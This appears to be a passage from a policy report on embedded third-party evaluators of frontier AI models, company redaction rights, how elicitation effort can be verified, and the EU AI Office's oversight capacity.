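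Two companies have begun to give outsiders such access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

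For Model X, an embedded evaluator could compare the reported budget with the computing logs and confirm that the developer had written its decision rules before testing. The evaluator could also read a sample of failed attempts to see whether refusals or software bugs had caused them, and check that the helpful-only version was as capable as the final model. These checks need far less computing than repeating the tests, but the evaluator could do them only if the agreed scope covered elicitation. Redacting the number of attempts or the description of the scaffold could make the published report almost useless for judging elicitation effort.

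Embedded evaluators also need checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that they should publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible, so that other scientists can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Cotra works with METR and acknowledges that its report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code. She also doubts that companies' current safety claims are precise enough to verify. This objection applies less to a stated elicitation budget, because an evaluator can check whether a team made 500 attempts, even if it's unclear what the results mean for society.

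Unlike embedded evaluators, the AI Office has the legal power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a company to correct problems. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. But it may not have enough specialists to examine elicitation closely. The Code's lead drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that it would struggle to recruit them under the Commission's normal hiring rules.

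Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies don't have to disclose important judgements, such as when to stop testing, and proposes a public classification of these choices. The problem is smaller for companies that have signed the Code, because they have agreed to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to justify some of their choices of method if the AI Office asks. A decision to stop testing would probably count as a key decision, but the public might not see it.

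The European Commission has not yet settled how embedded evaluation should work. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. The questions include what evaluators should have access to, when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if a redaction affects its conclusions.
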